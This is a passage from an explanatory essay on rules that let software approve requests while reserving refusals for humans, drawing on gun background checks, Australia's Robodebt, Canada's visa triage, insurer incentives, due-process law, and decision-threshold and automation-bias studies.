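Survivors and the victims' families sued the government for negligence. A trial court dismissed the cases, the Fourth Circuit revived them, and in 2021 the Justice Department agreed to pay $88 million to settle them. The payment could not make the error compensable in the sense used here.

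### Wrongful gun denials and longer waits

A buyer whom the FBI wrongly refuses can appeal to the FBI over the accuracy of the record, ask it to keep a file that prevents the same mistake in future checks, or sue for a court order, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota. These remedies take time and perhaps a lawyer, but he can still buy the gun once the decision is corrected. However, a correction might come too late for someone in immediate danger who needs the gun for self-defense, such as a woman whose former partner has threatened to kill her.

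After the shooting, the Justice Department's inspector general examined the three-day waiting period, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI’s lapse on Dylann Roof’s gun purchase renews calls for stricter controls* (2015). Congress has since extended it only for some buyers under 21. Under a 2022 law, the FBI must contact state and local agencies about these buyers, and can hold a sale for up to ten business days if it needs to investigate a possible juvenile record. If it hasn't decided by then, the law again lets the dealer sell.

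The FBI issued over 1,900 denials in more than 200,000 checks on buyers under 21, according to *FBI*, a local news report in the Boerne Star. Of those denials, 527 were based solely on information from the added outreach, or about one extra denial for every 380 checks. The figures don't show how many of those 527 buyers would have hurt anyone, or how many others waited longer for a gun they were entitled to buy.

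### When the operator wants its money back

Even a mistaken payment can be hard to reverse, because the recipient may have spent the money. Suppose software misreads a woman's lease and pays her $3,000 too much in housing benefit over a year, and she spends it on rent. To recover the money, the agency might deduct $30 a week from her benefit for 100 weeks.

For her, the deduction is a new adverse decision because it reduces something she already has. She may even be worse off than if the agency had paid the right amount from the start, because she might then have rented a cheaper apartment. A wrongful approval can therefore amount to a delayed denial that also leaves the recipient in debt.

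The agency could instead write off the $3,000. The mistake would then not harm her, and the agency could absorb the loss far more easily than she could. This is a better defense of automatic payments than the claim that operators can reverse them, though it weakens if many people learn to obtain such payments on purpose.

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme automated the recovery of suspected benefit overpayments. Software compared the fortnightly earnings benefit recipients had reported with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the recipient didn't supply other evidence, the software often spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the result.

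Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, or A$26,000. He then lost his job, claimed unemployment benefit for the other half, and correctly reported that he was earning nothing. The software divided A$26,000 by 26 fortnights and treated him as having earned A$1,000 in each. He appeared to have hidden income during every fortnight on benefits, and had to find old payslips or bank records to prove otherwise.

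In 2019 the government conceded in court that such averages were not enough to establish a debt. When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, or nearly A$2,000 each on average. It refunded the money and canceled the remaining debts. It also paid A$112 million under the settlement and agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million.

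The refunds reversed only part of the harm. A royal commission that reported in 2023 heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

Many of the original payments had been correct, so Robodebt often created errors instead of fixing them. An approve-only rule that covered only new requests would not have prevented this, because the government had already approved the payments. The rule must also cover recovery, so that a human examines what a person actually earned before anyone demands money back. Otherwise, an operator could use software to reclaim payments that software had approved.

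### How Canada rated its visa system

Canada requires federal agencies to assess the effects of automated decision systems, including how reversible those effects are. Agencies answer a questionnaire, and the weighted answers place the system on one of four impact levels, which determines the safeguards that apply. At the two highest levels, for effects that are difficult or impossible to reverse, Canada's directive on automated decisions requires a human to make the final decision.

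Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's system for visitor visa applications from abroad is at level 2, according to the department's reply to a parliamentary question (*CIMM*, 2023). *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) explains that this level is for moderate, reversible effects. The department also rated the effects on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the system automates only favorable findings.

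Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada uses a system that sorts temporary resident applications by complexity and finds some applicants eligible by itself. An officer must still check for reasons to keep the person out, such as a criminal record, and may reconsider eligibility. The system "never refuses or recommends refusing applications", according to the department's *Advanced data analytics to help IRCC officers sort and process temporary resident* (2022). The Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department* lists similar tools for work permits. A mistaken approval by one of these tools is easy to reverse, because an officer handles the case before the applicant receives a visa or permit.

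Das and colleagues compared the department's assessment with about 3,200 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration. About 5 percent of the posts were about visitor visas. One pregnant woman wrote that Canada had refused her parents' visas and she needed their support before her due date in November. Another person was planning a permit application because of a time-sensitive job offer. Others wrote that the official processing time had risen from around 210 days to more than 390.

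These applicants feared losses that a later visa could not repair. Their posts don't show whether the woman's parents missed the birth or whether the other applicant lost the job. They also don't show that the software caused any refusal or delay, since officers make the refusals and the people posting rarely mention algorithms. Reddit users who post about their visas are probably more worried than most applicants.

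Still, the posts point to a weakness in the rating. A refusal is formally reversible because the applicant can usually apply again, but a visa granted in January doesn't help parents who wanted to attend a birth in November. According to Das and colleagues, the department's assessment treats refusals as reversible. If that is correct, irreversibility can't explain why Canada reserves refusals for officers. Irreversibility could justify the rule if the applicants are right, but then the assessment understates the effects a refusal can have.

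### What a rule based on irreversibility would require

Irreversibility justifies an approve-only rule when a denial withholds something urgent and a wrongful approval mainly costs the operator money. These conditions hold for much of health care, including nursing and most scans, and for benefits that people need for food or rent. But when both mistakes are easy to correct, denials need human review no more than approvals do. When a wrongful approval could kill someone or destroy something irreplaceable, approvals may need human review more than denials do.

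A rule based on irreversibility would sort decisions by what each mistake could do:

| | Operator can reverse or compensate for a wrongful approval | Wrongful approval is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrongful denial is irreversible** | Software may approve, but a human must refuse (continued nursing care) | A human decides both ways (major surgery) |
| **Operator can reverse or compensate for a wrongful denial** | Software may decide both ways, with an easy appeal (a bill already paid) | Software may refuse, but a human must approve (demolition of a historic building) |

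Gun sales are mostly like the demolition permit, in that a wrongful approval is harder to undo than a wrongful denial, except when the buyer is in immediate danger. But having a human approve all 11 million transactions a year would add little, because examiners would mostly be looking at empty search results. It would make more sense to let software approve buyers with no adverse record and end the three-day default for the rest, so that no doubtful sale could go ahead until an examiner decided. Buyers would then need some other protection against endless delay, such as a right to take the case to a judge after ten days.

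Operators can often avoid an irreversible mistake by taking a temporary step while a human decides. In Clemens's case, software could have extended her nursing care for a week and sent her file to a physician. If the physician had found the care unnecessary, the insurer would have paid for one extra week. This protects patients only if the insurer bears that cost. Patients with little money may decline the extra care if they might have to repay it, as Medicaid patients sometimes must after an appeal.

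An operator that relies on being able to reverse its approvals also has to look for wrongful ones. It could have a human recheck a random sample of automatic approvals soon enough to reverse any mistakes. A city, for example, should recheck its demolition permits before the work starts.

The main difficulty is deciding which category a request belongs to. Operators have an interest in rating their own mistakes as mild, so a regulator should assign the categories or at least check them. Even then, identical requests can have very different stakes. A refused visitor visa may make one family miss a vacation and prevent another from seeing a dying relative. The application form could ask for the date after which an approval would come too late, and why. An officer could then decide urgent cases first, but would have to ask for proof, because applicants would soon learn that an urgent date moves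 them up the queue.

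## Reasons for the rule that do not depend on irreversibility

Irreversible harm is a weak explanation for some approve-only rules, such as Canada's visa rule or SB 1120 when it applies to bills that patients have already paid. Defenders of such rules can also cite the operator's financial interest, the benefits it owes people, its duty to explain a refusal, and the applicant's consent to an approval.

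### The operator's interest

An insurer that wrongly refuses a $1,000 treatment keeps the $1,000 unless the patient gets the refusal overturned. If one patient in ten succeeds, the insurer keeps $900 on average, before penalties and handling costs. If it wrongly approves the treatment, it loses $1,000. The insurer therefore has a good reason to look for wrongful approvals by its software and much less reason to look for wrongful denials. Requiring a human to make refusals adds a check on the mistakes the insurer is least likely to correct by itself. This reason for the rule does not depend on proof that insurers have acted on the incentive.

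The incentive to deny varies in strength. When a company administers an employer's self-funded plan, its denials save the employer's money rather than its own. A benefits agency makes no profit but has a budget to protect. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq 2020), a law review article that opposes such a right, concedes that agencies may have financial reasons to leave flawed records uncorrected. A visa office saves little by turning away a tourist, so the argument does not explain Canada's rule well.

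A more serious problem is that the physician who reviews refusals usually works for the insurer too. Moving the decision from the insurer's software to its employee doesn't remove the financial interest.

The rule makes refusing more expensive. If a physician costs $180 an hour and spends ten minutes on each file, each refusal costs the insurer $30, while software can refuse thousands of requests for almost nothing. Economy for Everyone's *AI and Claims & Eligibility Systems* warns that AI makes it cheap for institutions to deny, delay or close cases while applicants still do all the work of contesting them. Huq accepts that a human decision can add friction to the use of power, but he thinks the desirability of that friction depends on the activity.

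The physician also has a license to lose. But these protections only work if the physician actually reviews the claim. If the physician spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, as alleged at Cigna, their time would cost six cents per refusal.

### Benefits the operator owes

A government may have to follow a fair procedure to take away a benefit that someone has a right to, but not to grant it. The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York did not let welfare recipients appear in person or through a lawyer, or question witnesses, before it stopped their payments. The recipients argued that this violated the Due Process Clause of the Constitution, which forbids states to deprive people of property without a fair procedure.

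The Court held that the clause covered welfare, which it called "not mere charity" (quoted in Ballotpedia's *Goldberg v. Kelly*). Before ending the payments, the state had to explain its reasons and hold a hearing. Recipients could bring a lawyer, confront the witnesses against them and present their case orally to the person deciding it. That person had to be impartial, could not have taken part in the decision under review, and had to state the reasons and evidence for the outcome.

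The Due Process Clause protects people against deprivation, so a state that grants a benefit in full owes the recipient no hearing. The same asymmetry supports an approve-only rule, but *Goldberg v. Kelly* requires much more than a human decision. A caseworker who reads a file alone and ends the payments has not held a hearing. The ruling does not stop software from proposing to end payments, provided the hearing comes first.

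In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron argued that automation had weakened these protections. Recipients did not get meaningful notice, and hearing officers tended to presume that the computer was right. She also argued that the test from a later case, *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which weighs the benefits of additional procedures against their cost, works badly when one software fault affects many people.

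Suppose an expert would charge $100,000 to find out why a benefits program makes a certain mistake, and the mistake costs each victim $500. The expense wouldn't make sense for a single case, but if the program has made the mistake 2,000 times, the victims have lost $1 million. A human who reviews refusals one at a time could also miss the scale of the loss unless the agency compares the cases.

*The Automated Administrative State*, a later article on the same problem, describes a "pernicious pattern of bizarre and unintelligible outcomes" in legal challenges over denied benefits and rights. Garrett (2025) reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Procedural Due Process* that judges have begun to enforce existing due process rights against automated decisions.

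*Goldberg* is a weaker precedent for most approve-only rules than it appears, because those rules mainly cover new requests, and the Supreme Court has not settled whether first-time applicants have the same protection as people already receiving benefits. The Due Process Clause restricts governments, not private insurers. It may also seem circular to argue that an insurer owes a patient a scan when the dispute is about whether she meets the criteria for it.

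The moral argument can hold despite these legal limits. A patient who has paid her premiums has a contract that entitles her to a scan if she meets the criteria, and a benefits applicant has a similar claim under the statute. Neither should have to prove that claim to get a fair decision on it. But the argument doesn't apply to a loan or a visitor visa that the operator may refuse at its discretion.

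Strong protection against losing a benefit can also make it harder to get one. In his *Goldberg* dissent, Justice Hugo Black predicted that a government that couldn't easily stop payments would investigate applicants more thoroughly before starting them. An agency today might set its software to approve fewer cases automatically and refer more of them to staff.

### An explanation from someone answerable

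Patients usually want to know why an insurer refused a scan, but they rarely ask why it approved one. France's data protection act of 1978 recognized this difference. According to a translation quoted by Bygrave, it entitled people to know and dispute the data and logic behind automated results "asserted against" them.

The European Commission had related reasons for Article 15 of the 1995 directive, but they concerned participation and responsibility rather than explanation. It feared that institutions would judge people solely on a "data shadow", the picture of a person that records provide, and that a decision-maker who deferred to a computer would be "abdicating his own responsibilities". A separate article gave people a right to know the logic behind automated decisions. Bygrave thought this required operators to understand and document their own software.

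Together, these ideas suggest that a person who is refused should get an explanation from someone who is accountable for the refusal. Software may explain refusals better than people do. A chain of if-then statements can show exactly which condition a request failed. Huq points out that human reasoning can be as opaque as a machine's and that officials make many decisions without giving reasons. For more complex systems, Duke Law's *How to Protect Due Process Rights in the Age of AI* (2026) describes Garrett's proposal that governments use "glass box" AI, whose reasoning people can interpret.

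Even a clear explanation is not enough if nobody can respond to the applicant's answer. If an insurer's software refuses a scan because it finds no record of physical therapy, the patient may reply that her clinic recorded the therapy under another name. She then needs someone who can understand her reply and change the decision.

A person can also sign a refusal without having worked out the reasons it gives. *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), an article on the public law blog AUSPUBLAW, discusses Nevada's plan to use AI to draft rulings on unemployment benefits. The tool would analyze hearing transcripts and documents and recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim. A human referee would sign the ruling if they agreed and revise it if they didn't. Nevada hoped to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes, which would leave the referee little chance to check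 the evidence, so the signed explanation sent to the claimant might not reflect the referee's own reasoning.

The need for a person who can answer for a denial doesn't require an approve-only rule. An insurer could let its software refuse a scan, state which condition the request failed, and give the patient the phone number of a physician with the power to reverse the decision. The patient would lack only a human review of her case before the refusal took effect.

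Some people would consider that omission disrespectful in itself. Bygrave suggested that being judged by a machine could insult a person's dignity. But he thought a job applicant might find an automated personality test demeaning even if it got him the job, so this concern applies to approvals as well as refusals.

### Getting what you asked for

When software approves a request in full, the applicant gets what she asked for and usually has no complaint. The European exemptions for satisfied requests rely on this idea.

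Consent can explain why software may approve a request, but not why only a human may refuse one. Nobody consents to a library's late fee, for example, yet few people would insist that a librarian consider each one.

Consent to an approval can also be weak, because people may ask for something that harms them or may not know that they could get something better. Bygrave's borrower, for example, accepts a worse loan than she qualifies for. In *Myopic Consumer Law* (2020), Andrew Hayashi argues that the chance to buy now and pay later tempts people to act against their long-term interests, and that lenders sell credit products that exploit this temptation.

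For many requests this is a minor worry. A patient who asks for a knee scan has her doctor's advice, and a traveler knows what a travel authorization is for. Human approval wouldn't necessarily help a borrower, since a loan officer who never asks about her rent protects her no better than software does. Asking the right questions helps, and software can ask some of them.

An operator might also try to justify automated refusals by consent, for example by offering a faster answer to applicants who agree in advance to let software refuse them. The GDPR allows automated decisions based on explicit consent. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021), a book chapter about limiting such contracts, argues that nobody should induce vulnerable people to give up basic rights, even if those people would probably be better off. This objection doesn't apply to automatic approval, because a person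 who gets what she requested has consented to the result as well as the procedure.

### The case for letting software refuse

Many governments, including the EU, China and Canada, have endorsed some version of a right to a human decision, according to the paper *The right to human decision*. Huq argues against such a right in decisions by the state. He discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose application for federal housing assistance failed an automated background check. The check had flagged her by mistake, and the error was discovered only when a conscientious employee looked into it.

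Huq doesn't defend what happened to Taylor, but he thinks it is misleading to judge a system by one mistake. He cares about how many mistakes the whole system makes with and without human review. He argues that machine-learning tools often make fewer errors than people on tasks that both can perform.

His best evidence comes from criminal justice. Until 2005, federal judges had to follow sentencing guidelines that worked like a simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply and in some places almost doubled. Some studies also found larger racial disparities. He also cites research in which probation officers who overrode risk assessment tools made the predictions less accurate.

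Human refusals are harder to test as well. An auditor can run an insurer's software on 10,000 old requests, change one fact in each, and see which results change. She can't do this with a physician, who may remember a case or judge it differently on another day. Huq also doubts that people always prefer to have a human judge them. A welfare applicant may find it humiliating to have a powerful stranger examine her flaws, and the stranger may dislike her.

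Huq also rejects a right to human review that applies only to adverse outcomes, which closely resembles an approve-only rule. He makes three objections:

- Reviewers will reverse some correct refusals as well as mistaken ones. In a welfare program, the money may then go to someone who doesn't qualify instead of someone who does. People with more money or knowledge may also be more likely to seek review.
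- If the law lists exactly which facts matter, an applicant can't improve her case by raising others.
- Correcting cases one at a time may delay the repair of the software that caused the mistakes.

Part of the objection about reversals applies only when people must ask for a review. Under an approve-only rule, every applicant gets a human decision before a refusal, so wealth and persistence don't determine whose case a human sees. Reviewers can still approve people who don't qualify. A fixed list of relevant facts doesn't help when the software has one of those facts wrong, as in Taylor's case. The rule can delay repairs, but an operator can reduce that danger by studying the referred cases that its reviewers approve.

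The sentencing and probation evidence also has limited relevance to a knee scan. It concerns punishment and predictions of future crime, while an insurer's software mostly checks whether a file meets written conditions. Huq himself would not give machines decisions with ethical components. Solove and Matsumi go further in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2023), arguing that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. They also argue that human failings alone don't show that replacing people with machines would be an improvement.

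Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the tool must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards of performance. He would also require it to respect due process, privacy and equality. Such a right could help an applicant more than a tired reviewer would, but someone has to check that the tool is well calibrated, and that shouldn't be left solely to an insurer that profits from refusals.

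### Would an appeal be enough?

Reviewers would spend less time if software could refuse requests and applicants could appeal to a human. Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 requests a year and its software approves 70,000. Under an approve-only rule, humans must decide the other 30,000, which takes 5,000 hours at ten minutes each. If the software refused all 30,000 and 11.5 percent of the applicants appealed, reviewing the appeals would take 575 hours.

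Patients appeal 11.5 percent of Medicare Advantage denials, according to Economy for Everyone, a secondary source. At that rate, 26,550 of the hypothetical applicants would never have a human consider their requests. The insurer would save time because people didn't appeal, whether or not they had a good case. *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion article in The Contrarian, similarly argues that the poor, the sick and the disabled are least able to bring lawsuits.

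An appeal can take the place of having a human decide first if most people with a good case will appeal and can wait for the result. A building contractor who applies for 50 permits a year will probably contest a mistaken refusal. A patient recovering from a stroke may not, so a system that relies only on appeals would protect her poorly even if its reviewers were excellent.

### A lender that profits from approving

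In health insurance, the four arguments all fit an approve-only rule. High-cost lending separates them because the lender's interest runs the other way.

Suppose a lender offers a woman $1,000, to be repaid at $200 a month for a year. She can't afford the loan, but by skipping rent she makes eight payments before she defaults. The lender has collected $1,600, or $600 more than it lent, before its own costs. It has little reason to look for such mistaken approvals, but it loses profit whenever it mistakenly refuses a good customer. Under the operator-interest argument, a human must therefore check this lender's approvals, while refusals can be left to software. An ordinary bank that loses money on most defaults has the opposite incentive, so the Commission's 1992 example of automatic lending suits it better.

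The entitlement argument gives no reason to require a human for approvals or refusals, because the lender doesn't owe the woman a loan. The need for an explanation she can answer is a reason to have a human handle refusals. Her consent would justify letting software approve the loan, but only if she understood the terms and how the repayments would affect her budget. If a legislature applied SB 1120's rule to high-cost lending, people would have to review refusals, but software could still approve loans alone, including the mistaken approvals that profit lenders most.

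### A permit that affects the neighbor

When a homeowner applies to build a two-story extension that would block a neighbor's sunlight, the homeowner consents to an approval but the neighbor doesn't. Consent therefore cannot justify approving the extension automatically unless the neighbor also agrees or, less convincingly, fails to object after proper notice.

If the plans meet the building code, the city may owe the homeowner a permit, so the entitlement argument supports requiring a human to make any refusal. It supports the same requirement for approvals if the code gives the neighbor a right, such as a minimum distance between buildings. Similarly, the city should give an explanation to a homeowner whose application fails and to a neighbor whose objection fails.

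The city's interest depends on how it raises money. If it charges the same fee for every application, it gains little from either approving or denying it. If it charges only for permits it grants, or collects more property tax from larger houses, it has a reason to approve too many applications.

| Argument | Health insurer | High-cost lender | Building permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's interest | Human for refusals | Human for approvals | Depends on what the city gains |
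| Entitlement | Human for refusals | No human required | Human for refusals, and for approvals that affect a neighbor's legal rights |
| Answerable explanation | Human for refusals | Human for refusals | Human for refusals, and for approvals over an objection |
| Consent | Software may approve | Software may approve if the borrower understands the loan | Software may approve if the neighbor agrees |

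Where the arguments conflict, a legislature doesn't have to require a human for every decision. The lender could have a person check affordability before each approval, while its software refused other applicants and gave them the name of an employee who could reconsider. The city's software could still approve unopposed permits, as long as no neighbor's legal rights were in doubt.

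## What happens to the cases the machine does not approve

Under an approve-only rule, an operator still has to choose which requests the software should approve and which it should refer to reviewers. Reviewers spend too much time on easy files if the software refers too many requests, but if it refers too few, it approves some that don't meet the criteria. The best choice depends on how serious each kind of mistake is and how well the reviewers decide.

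### When to approve, refer or refuse

Let *p* be the probability that a request is valid, meaning that it meets the criteria. Three costs matter:

- *A* is the cost of a wrongful approval.
- *D* is the cost of a wrongful denial.
- *R* is the cost of a referral, including the reviewer's time, the applicant's wait and the average cost of the reviewer's own mistakes.

If software approves a request, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × A. If it refuses, it is wrong with probability p, and the expected cost is p × D. A referral costs R. Approving is cheaper than referring when (1 − p) × A is less than R, and refusing is cheaper than referring when p × D is less than R. Solving each for p gives two thresholds:

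*approve if p > 1 − R/A; refuse if p < R/D; otherwise refer*

Suppose a wrongful approval costs $1,000, a wrongful denial costs $5,000 because a patient goes without care, and a referral costs $50. The software should then approve requests that are more than 95 percent likely to be valid, deny those that are less than 1 percent likely, and refer the rest.

An approve-only rule sets the second threshold to zero, so the insurer must pay $50 to review each nearly hopeless request that its software would otherwise have refused. For a request with a 0.5 percent chance of being valid, an automatic refusal would have cost $25 on average, so the rule adds $25. The rule cannot add more than $50 per request, and with these costs it affects few requests.

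The ban affects many more requests when a wrongful denial does little harm. If D is $100, as it might be for a small bill that the patient has already paid, the second threshold rises to 0.5. Software would then refuse every request that was more likely invalid than valid, but the ban requires reviewers to read them all.

The patient bears most of the cost of a denial, D, but the insurer sets the thresholds. An insurer that counted only its own losses might set D at $100 when the true cost is $5,000. An approve-only rule prevents the automatic denials that would result, even if no one agrees on the true value of D.

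C. K. Chow published the basic rule in 1970 for pattern-recognition programs that could decline to classify an item. Chow assumed that all mistakes were equally bad, so a single number set both thresholds, as Hu explains in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the two-class version. If a referral is a fifth as bad as a mistake, the program should answer "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, answer "no" when it is below 0.2, and refer everything in between.

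Hu lets the two mistakes have different costs, which leads to the thresholds used here. He also gives another researcher's result that a referral is worthwhile only if its cost, R, is less than A × D / (A + D), or about $833 in the insurance example. Above that limit, referral would never be worthwhile for software that could both approve and refuse.

A fixed value for R ignores the fact that a reviewer's mistakes cost more when the request is likely to be valid. Suppose a review costs $50, and the reviewer catches every invalid request but wrongly refuses 10 percent of valid ones. A referral then costs 50 + 0.1 × p × 5,000, or 50 + 500p. The threshold for refusing rises only from 1 percent to 1.1 percent, but the threshold for approving falls from 95 percent to about 63 percent. Reviewer errors of this kind are therefore a good reason to approve more requests automatically, but give little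 reason to let software refuse them.

The if-then programs that insurers commonly use don't calculate a probability, but an insurer can estimate one by having physicians check a sample of the requests that pass a program's checklist. If 97 of every 100 are valid, the checklist is strict enough for a 95 percent threshold.

### An example with 1,000 requests

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests, of which 800 are valid. Its software approves 600 and refers 400.

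| | All requests | Approved by software | Referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 800 | 590 | 210 |
| Invalid | 200 | 10 | 190 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| Share invalid | 20% | 1.7% | 47.5% |

The software approves mostly valid requests, so the share of invalid ones rises from 20 percent of all requests to 47.5 percent of those it refers. Even so, more than half of the people it refers meet the criteria.

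A reviewer who wrongly refuses 10 percent of valid requests would make 80 such mistakes if she decided all 1,000 requests. If she decides only the referred cases and still refuses 10 percent of the valid ones, she makes 21. Automatic approval therefore prevents 59 wrongful denials. It also produces ten wrongful approvals, some of which she might have made herself. At the costs above, it saves $295,000 and loses at most $10,000.

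The gain disappears if the reviewer wrongly refuses more than 38 percent of the 210 valid applicants referred to her, which is about 80 people. Below that rate, total wrongful refusals fall, but referred applicants can still be worse off. At 25 percent, for example, she would wrongly refuse about 53 people instead of 80, but a valid referred applicant would face a one-in-four chance of refusal, compared with one in ten if she treated all valid applicants alike.

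### Referred cases are harder

The 10 percent figure is an average over easy and hard files. A reviewer who refuses 10 percent of all valid requests might refuse only 2 percent of the 590 easy ones, or about 12, and 32 percent of the 210 hard ones, or about 68. If software takes over the easy files and the reviewer handles the hard ones as before, the software prevents about 12 mistakes, far fewer than the 59 you would get by applying the 10 percent average to the easy files. The other 68 remain.

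In the extreme case, all 80 mistakes were already among the hard files, so automatic approval prevents none of them, and her error rate on those files is 38 percent. A higher rate would mean that she had become worse at judging the same files.

A reviewer might make better decisions when an algorithm approves the easy files. If it approves 600 of her 1,000 files, she could spend two and a half times as long on each of the other 400, enough to call a clinic about a missing therapy record. But if the insurer cuts reviewers' hours by 60 percent, they have the same few minutes per file as before and no easy files on which to save time.

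### What a referral tells the reviewer

A reviewer under an approve-only rule knows before she opens each file that the software did not approve it, even if the software's analysis is hidden from her.

Suppose the knee patient's file contains an ambiguous letter from a therapist, and such letters are twice as common in invalid requests as in valid ones. In the full group, valid requests outnumber invalid ones four to one. The letter cuts the odds to two to one, so the request is 67 percent likely to be valid. In the referred group, the odds start at 210 to 190, and the same letter lowers the probability to 36 percent. A reviewer who approves any request that is more likely valid than not would approve the scan in the full group and refuse it in the referred group.

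This reasoning would be sound if the letter told her something new. But the software may have referred the case because of that letter. She would then count it twice, once as a reason for the referral and again when she read it.

Breast cancer screening offers some evidence of how the mix of cases affects experts. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used mammograms of 379 women with cancer and 379 healthy women from a Swedish hospital, a much higher proportion of cancer than in ordinary screening. Three radiologists read the images without knowing this proportion. Working without AI, they would have called back 124 of the healthy women for more tests. The hospital's own radiologists had called back six of these women during routine screening.

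Calling back a healthy woman is roughly like refusing a valid request, since both wrongly treat someone as a problem case. The study radiologists also found more of the cancers, 307 compared with 232. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually sensed that cancer was common in the set and became quicker to suspect it.

The comparison has weaknesses. The two groups had different readers, the original readers could see each woman's biopsy history and reported symptoms, and two of the three study radiologists were also authors of the paper. Readers may also raise false alarms more freely in a study, where no patient will be worried by them. The increase from six to 124 is large, but the mix of cases may explain only part of it.

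*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* describes an experiment in which researchers slipped cancer cases into the normal work of a 14-radiologist practice, keeping cancer at about 1 percent of cases. The practice missed a larger share of these cancers than radiologists did in a laboratory session where cancer was common. Similarly, an insurance reviewer who reads mostly valid requests may overlook the occasional invalid one. Removing the easy approvals from her queue would make her more alert to invalid requests but also more suspicious of valid ones.

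Another experiment tested what happens when people know that software has withheld an answer. In *selective prediction*, a program shows its prediction in some cases and leaves others to a person. For *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 259 American clinicians written cases of hospital patients who were struggling to breathe. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these, or none. The clinicians chose which treatments to give.

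The clinicians first treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw all of the AI's predictions. For the other group, the researchers withheld the wrong predictions, along with a few correct ones, and showed the message "the model defers to you". Wrong predictions lowered the accuracy of treatment decisions from 62 to 50 percent, and withholding them recovered part of the loss. But clinicians left more patients without a treatment they needed when the model deferred than when there was no AI. The effect was strongest among clinicians who had never used AI in their practice.

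Before they could continue, these clinicians had to confirm that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". They knew that a missing prediction was not a "no", yet they treated less often. If insurance physicians reacted the same way, telling them that a referral is not a judgment on the merits would not be enough. The experiment doesn't show that insurance physicians would react this way, because treating a patient and approving a payment are different decisions, and the clinicians also saw predictions for the patient's other conditions.

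*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) found, in experiments with wildlife conservation data, that people's accuracy depended on whether they were told that the AI had deferred and whether they saw its prediction.

Results from actual screening programs are more encouraging. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* pooled several studies of programs in which software sorted mammograms so that radiologists could concentrate on the riskier ones. The programs found about as many cancers as before and called back 11 percent fewer women. The software in each study was tuned to preserve the usual detection rate, and the change in callbacks varied widely between studies. Still, total false alarms can fall even if radiologists become more suspicious of the remaining images, just as wrongful denials fall in the insurance example as long as the reviewer's error rate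 stays below 38 percent.

The possible causes are also hard to separate. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* lists several reasons why radiologists might read differently after software has removed the normal-looking mammograms: they have fewer images to read, cancer is more common in those images, and they know that software has already sorted them.

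An operator can weaken the signal by mixing some requests that the software would have approved into the reviewers' queue, without marking them. If the insurer in the example added 100 of its 600 approvals at random, the invalid share of the queue would fall from 47.5 to about 38 percent, and reviewers would have a quarter more work. They could also no longer assume that a file was in the queue because the software had not approved it. The operator could use the extra files to measure how often reviewers refused requests that were almost certainly valid.

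### Why some groups wait for a human more often

Software refers some groups more often than others even when their members are equally likely to qualify. One cause is a shortage of past cases. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 past requests from patients with a common condition and 50 from patients with a rare one, and 98 percent of the requests in each group proved valid. A standard statistical formula gives a 99 percent confidence interval of about 96.5 to 98.9 percent for the common condition and 85 to 99.8 percent for the rare one. If the insurer wants to be confident that at least 95 percent of a group's requests are valid before approving them automatically, its software can approve the first group but must refer the second.

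Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, used records of kidneys from deceased donors to test a program that defers uncertain cases. The program recommended whether to offer a kidney in the normal waiting-list order or send it elsewhere before it deteriorated, but only if the whole confidence interval fell on one side of the threshold. It made a recommendation in 93.5 percent of the test cases and deferred the other 6.5 percent, including those where its two component models disagreed.

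Withholding automatic approval when there is little data protects the operator against confident but poorly supported guesses. But it burdens people whose cases are rare in the records, such as a patient with an unusual disease or a self-employed applicant without ordinary payslips. If-then rules similarly burden applicants whose documents use words or formats that the rules don't recognize.

Software can also be confident and wrong about a group. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) examines programs that abstained when their confidence was low, using five collections of photographs, X-rays and text. Average accuracy rose as the programs abstained more, but the groups with the worst results often gained little. When the programs answered only half of the cases in one collection of sentence pairs, their accuracy rose from 65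 to 75 percent on the worst group and from 77 to 95 percent on the next-worst. In a collection of celebrity photographs, accuracy on the worst group fell.

One task was to find fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a tube, so a program can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, and these may be the patients no doctor has diagnosed.

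An approve-only rule protects a group whose requests the software wrongly rates as very likely invalid, because the software can only make those people wait for a reviewer.

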